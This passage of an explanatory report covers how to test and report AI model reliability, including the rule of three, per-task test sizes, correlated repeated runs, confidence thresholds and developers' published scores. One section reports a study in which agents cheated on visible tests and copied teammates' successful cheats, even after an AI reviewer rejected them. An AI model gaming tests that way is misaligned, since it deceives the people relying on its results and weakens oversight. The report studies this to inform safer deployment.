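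Several models were poor at learning about a partner through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more up front but revealed how good the partner was. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the immediate saving in 14 of them. When seven of these scenarios instead offered the same kind of information through an explicit audit, it bought the audit every time. A company that sees an agent order many audits therefore can't conclude that the agent is good at judging its partners.

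The test was easier than real delegation in one important way, because the models knew the odds and the costs. An agent that hands work to another agent usually has to guess both, and is likely to make the mistakes described earlier, such as using one average failure rate for every kind of task. Chu and Huang also ran each scenario only once per model, so their results don't show how consistent the models' choices are.

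Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents, based on six leading models, could see their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too.

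Agents that copy each other are a poor check on each other's work. If two agents each cheat on 10% of tasks and one nearly always copies the other, both will cheat on close to 10% of tasks. A common way of estimating this risk assumes that the agents cheat independently, which would put the figure at only 1%. A company that treats the agents' agreement as a check will be falsely reassured.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. After an AI reviewer had rejected one, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with no submissions to copy, where 70% of agents who had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. A company that runs teams of agents is probably safer removing a rejected cheat from the shared record than leaving it there with a warning label.

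## Testing and reporting reliability for the tasks that matter

Before a company lets a model work unchecked, it has to decide what failure rate it can accept. The formula for the value of a check gives this limit. If a check costs $25 and catches 80% of failures, and each failure costs $500, checking saves money only when the failure rate is above 25 / (0.8 × 500), or 6.25%. If each failure costs $5,000, the limit is 0.625%. A model is reliable enough to leave unchecked if there is good evidence that its failure rate on that job is below the limit.

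An unreliable chatbot can expose a company to legal liability. In 2024, Air Canada lost a case over its chatbot's answers. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends stricter limits for a chatbot that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. It also predicts that agents working alone in critical infrastructure will need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%.

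### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability *p*, and someone tests it on *n* tasks picked at random from the job. If the tests are independent, then:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n

A clean result is convincing if a model that was too unreliable would rarely produce one. The usual standard for "rarely" is 5%, so set the chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

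When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing a failure rate under 1% takes about 300 clean tests, and showing a rate under 0.1% takes about 3,000. Ten good answers in a row might persuade many users, but they rule out only failure rates above 26%.

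*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to tests that try to get harmful replies out of a model. A model that gives such a reply to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Finding no harmful replies on 520 prompts shows only that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Developers could print this upper limit beside every zero they report, without running more tests.

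Even good models often fail the strictest version of the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tasks without a mistake. A tester can allow for some failures by planning a longer test:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the result looks good will approve unreliable models more than 5% of the time. Rejecting a model takes far fewer tests, since three failures in the first ten are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

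### Each kind of task needs its own test

A test result with no failures applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. If scanned forms make up a tenth of 299 test tasks, the model has handled about 30 forms, which shows only that its failure rate on forms is below about 10%. To show a rate under 1% separately for emails, spreadsheets and forms, an office needs 299 tests of each with no failures, or 897 in total. With ten kinds of task, it needs 2,990.

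When ten kinds are tested, a model just over the limit on all ten has about a 40% chance of passing on at least one kind by luck. Keeping that chance to 5% raises the requirement to 528 clean tests of each kind. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), on laser sensors that detect objects, likewise applies the minimum separately to each condition.

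*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a result that depends on the mix of models tested. Four language models translated plain descriptions into SysML, a language for describing engineered systems, and revised their output until it followed SysML's rules. All 604 attempts eventually succeeded, so the failure rate for the four models combined is below about 0.5%. If each model made a quarter of the attempts, the upper limit on any one model's failure rate is about 2%.

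The cost is easier to manage if the office sets a separate limit for each kind of task. With the prices at the start of this section, a job where a failure loses $500 needs 47 tests without a failure, while one where it loses $5,000 needs 478.

Test results also go out of date. Princeton's researchers recommend retesting at regular intervals, because an update can make a model less reliable even if it becomes more accurate. Results also depend on the reasoning effort setting. On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on the strictest score at the highest effort, 92.4% to 83.4%. At low effort, the older model scores higher, 80.9% to 74.3%. That reversal could be due to chance, but a company using the low setting shouldn't assume that the upgrade will help.

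### A repeated run is not a new task

Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 runs, but usually not 300 independent tests. An erratic model that fails 2% of runs at random has about a 0.2% chance of passing all 300. A patchy model that always fails the same 2% of tasks has a 55% chance, because it passes every run unless one of those tasks is among the 30.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent tests a set of runs is worth:

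effective tests = total runs / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *k* is the number of runs per task, and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task, which is 0 for the erratic model and 1 for the patchy one. Kelly and colleagues' results imply that *r* is about 0.95 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so six runs of one prompt give barely more information than one run.

New versions of a task provide more information than repeats. Among the exam's top 12 models, the correlation between prompts in the same family is only 0.09 to 0.20, so four variants provide roughly as much information as 2.5 to 3 independent tests. An office with a fixed budget will usually learn more about a whole job from new tasks than from repeats.

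Running a task repeatedly is the only way to find out whether a model sometimes fails it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran safety prompts 100 times each. Even with the randomness set to zero, about 5.5% of runs failed. If a prompt fails at that rate, there is a 75% chance that five runs will all pass. The paper concludes that testing with one or a few runs underestimates risk. That is true for any single prompt, but running many prompts once each still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate.

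### Looking where failures are likely

By the rule of three, showing 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within roughly 10% takes about ten million tests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method for models whose failures cluster.

They used school math problems with names and numbers that a program can change. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. So the researchers begin with random versions, note which values appear in the failures, and test those values more often. To correct for this, they give each failure a weight:

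weight = share of such tasks in normal use / share of such tasks in the test

If 2/7 appears in 5% of normal problems and 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing to reach the same precision. It also distinguished between two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time but failed at different rates on the same problem, 0.025% and 0.061%.

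The largest saving is probably not typical. Kim and colleagues tested three small models on problems with known answers and left out combinations with too few failures. They also took the majority answer from several runs, which removes random errors and leaves the clustered ones. For another model, the saving was about fourfold with a majority vote over four answers and sixteenfold with a vote over sixteen. If a model's errors were erratic, there would be no cluster to find.

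### Accepting only the confident answers

A model that isn't reliable enough for a whole job may be reliable enough for part of it. In selective use, the user accepts answers above a confidence threshold and refers the rest to a person. This depends on both calibration and discrimination, which is whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose three models each give 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and an office accepts any answer with a stated confidence of at least 90%:

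| Model | Stated confidence | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated only | 80% on all 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated and discriminating | 95% on 60 answers (57 right), 57.5% on 40 (23 right) | 60 | 3 |
| Discriminating only | 99% on the same 60, 95% on the other 40 | 100 | 20 |

The first model's average confidence exactly matches its accuracy, but its confidence does not help the office separate right answers from wrong ones. If the office lowered the threshold to 80%, it would accept all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones. With the second model, the office accepts 60 answers, 5% of which are wrong. Its staff check the other 40 and find 17 of the 20 errors, assuming they catch every error in the answers they check.

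The third model is badly overconfident, but the office can correct for this by comparing the model's past confidence with its past results. It would then set the threshold at 97% and get the same outcome as with the second model. No threshold would help with a model whose confidence does not distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

The office then has to test the threshold. To show an error rate under 1%, it needs 299 accepted answers without an error, or about 500 answers in total if 60% of them clear the threshold. The answers should come from new tasks, because a threshold chosen to fit old results will look better on those results than it is.

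For agents, weak discrimination is the main obstacle because it has improved much less than calibration. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent that can't tell when it is likely to fail can't pass the right cases to a person. Hedging in a chatbot's answer may not help either. On Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models hedged, by expressing doubt or offering alternatives, on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so we can't tell from these figures whether a hedge is a useful warning.

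### What developers could publish

Few users can run hundreds of tests, so they depend on what developers publish. Kelly and colleagues' results show how the scores by task category that Gans asks for could change a decision. These are the shares of prompt families in which a model got all 16 runs right:

| Model | Overall | Math and rules | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
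| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 76.4% | 86.6% | 74.2% | 72.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 93.3% | 83.7% | 62.4% | 47.9% |

GPT-6.1 Terra is well ahead of Gemini 4 Hydrogen overall. But for an office whose tasks are 80% math and rules and 20% reasoning and language, Hydrogen scores 91% and Terra scores 84%. Category scores are less reliable when they are based on few questions, and these categories are small, with 40 families for math and rules and only 18 for reasoning and language, so Hydrogen's lead there could be due to chance. Its weakness in vision is less likely to be.

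All-runs scores, such as pass^4 beside pass@1, would tell users how much of a model's failure is intermittent. They are easy to misread unless the developer states the number of runs. A model that fails 1% of runs at random scores 96% over four runs and 82% over 20. The simplest solution would be to publish the number of successful runs on each task, from which anyone could calculate the other scores. A developer could do this without releasing the questions, which might otherwise end up in training data. (Google DeepMind released 112 of its exam's 544 prompts and kept the rest private for this reason.)

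Zhang and colleagues want developers to measure worst-tail degradation, the drop in accuracy on the tenth of questions where irrelevant text lowers it most. This measure can make a weak model look robust. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1 lost 5.4 points on its worst-affected questions and GPT-5.4 lost 18.8, but GPT-4.1 got only 3.8% of the questions right without the irrelevant text, so its accuracy could not fall much further. A worst-tail figure therefore belongs next to the ordinary score. It is more useful for comparing models than for deciding which answers to check, because it is hard to recognise the questions that irrelevant text will affect.

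### What developers' reports contain

Recent reports from developers give users some of this information. Scores in Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* are pass@1 unless otherwise noted, and Google averages several trials on smaller benchmarks. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Anthropic averaged its coding scores for Claude Fable 5 over five trials. Averaging makes a score steadier, but it doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different tasks from run to run. Anthropic could also use the same five trials to calculate the share of tasks the model solved every time.

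Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists results by benchmark, covering areas such as coding, tool use and long documents. This rough breakdown by category helps a buyer whose work resembles one of the benchmarks. With Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind has also published all-runs scores for its own models and its competitors', which shows that a developer can report such scores.

Reports of zero failures or zero successes need particular care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked for zero or near-zero results in developers' documents and found that the developers counted different things. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly in the rule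 of three. A 0% rate reported without the number of tests is even less informative, since zero in 20 tests is consistent with a true rate of 13% and zero in 2,000 is not. The paper selected one document per developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

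### Warnings, training and other help

Better reports help little if users can't interpret them. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that an everyday user knows what a score of 85% on MMLU means. They suggest plain summaries of expected performance, wording that conveys uncertainty, statements of a model's limits, extra clicks before important decisions, and lessons about AI. They don't compare how well these measures work.

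In the experiments described earlier, the most useful help was about specific answers or the model's specific weaknesses. People judged a model more accurately when its wording matched its confidence, or after lessons on what it did badly. General guidance on using GPT-4 didn't prevent errors in the consultants' brand case, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even though they had to click to allow it. The experiments measured different things, so their results can't be used to rank the methods, but general advice and extra clicks seem to protect people poorly when they don't know which answer or action to doubt.

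Help meant to reduce over-reliance can also cause under-use, where users reject right answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a user accepts 98% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The user corrects half of the wrong answers they reject, and replaces any right answer they reject with a wrong one. Their final accuracy is 89.2%. If a warning above every answer then leads the user to accept only 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, over-reliance falls from 80% to 50%, which a study could report as a success, but accuracy falls to 83.5%.

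A warning that appeared mainly on doubtful answers would do better. If the user still accepted 97% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy would be 89.8%. The gain would still be small, because the user can correct only half of the errors they notice.

The experiments show signs of this problem. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study overestimated the models but would still have scored higher by following them more often, so a warning could have corrected their beliefs and lowered their scores. When people in Dreyfuss and Raux's first sample saw a less human-like AI, fewer handed everything over to it, but the number who chose the best plan did not rise. Some must therefore have made a different mistake, such as using the AI too little. Tests of warnings should count the right answers people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

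### Would a detailed profile confuse people?

Morris and colleagues propose showing users a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, perhaps in the document that comes with a new model. They think ten to twenty categories would be about right, since fewer could hide important weaknesses and more would be unwieldy. They acknowledge that such profiles may confuse people, and they didn't test one on users.

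The closest evidence comes from Stringham and colleagues' lessons, which were in effect a profile in words. Most people could use the information, but they seem to have applied some descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The study was too small to show whether a profile does more good than harm, but it suggests people may have more trouble matching a task to a category than reading the profile.

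A product could do some of that matching for them. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model could warn users when a request falls in a weak area, or recommend a different model. Someone who uploads a scanned form would then see one sentence about scanned forms instead of a chart with twenty bars. The full profile would still help whoever chooses a model for the whole office and has time to count the office's tasks.

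An experiment could compare these options. One group would see only a model's average score, another would see its full profile, and a third would see a short warning on tasks in the model's weak areas. Participants would then decide which tasks to give the model, and researchers would count how many failures each group accepted and how many good answers each group turned down.
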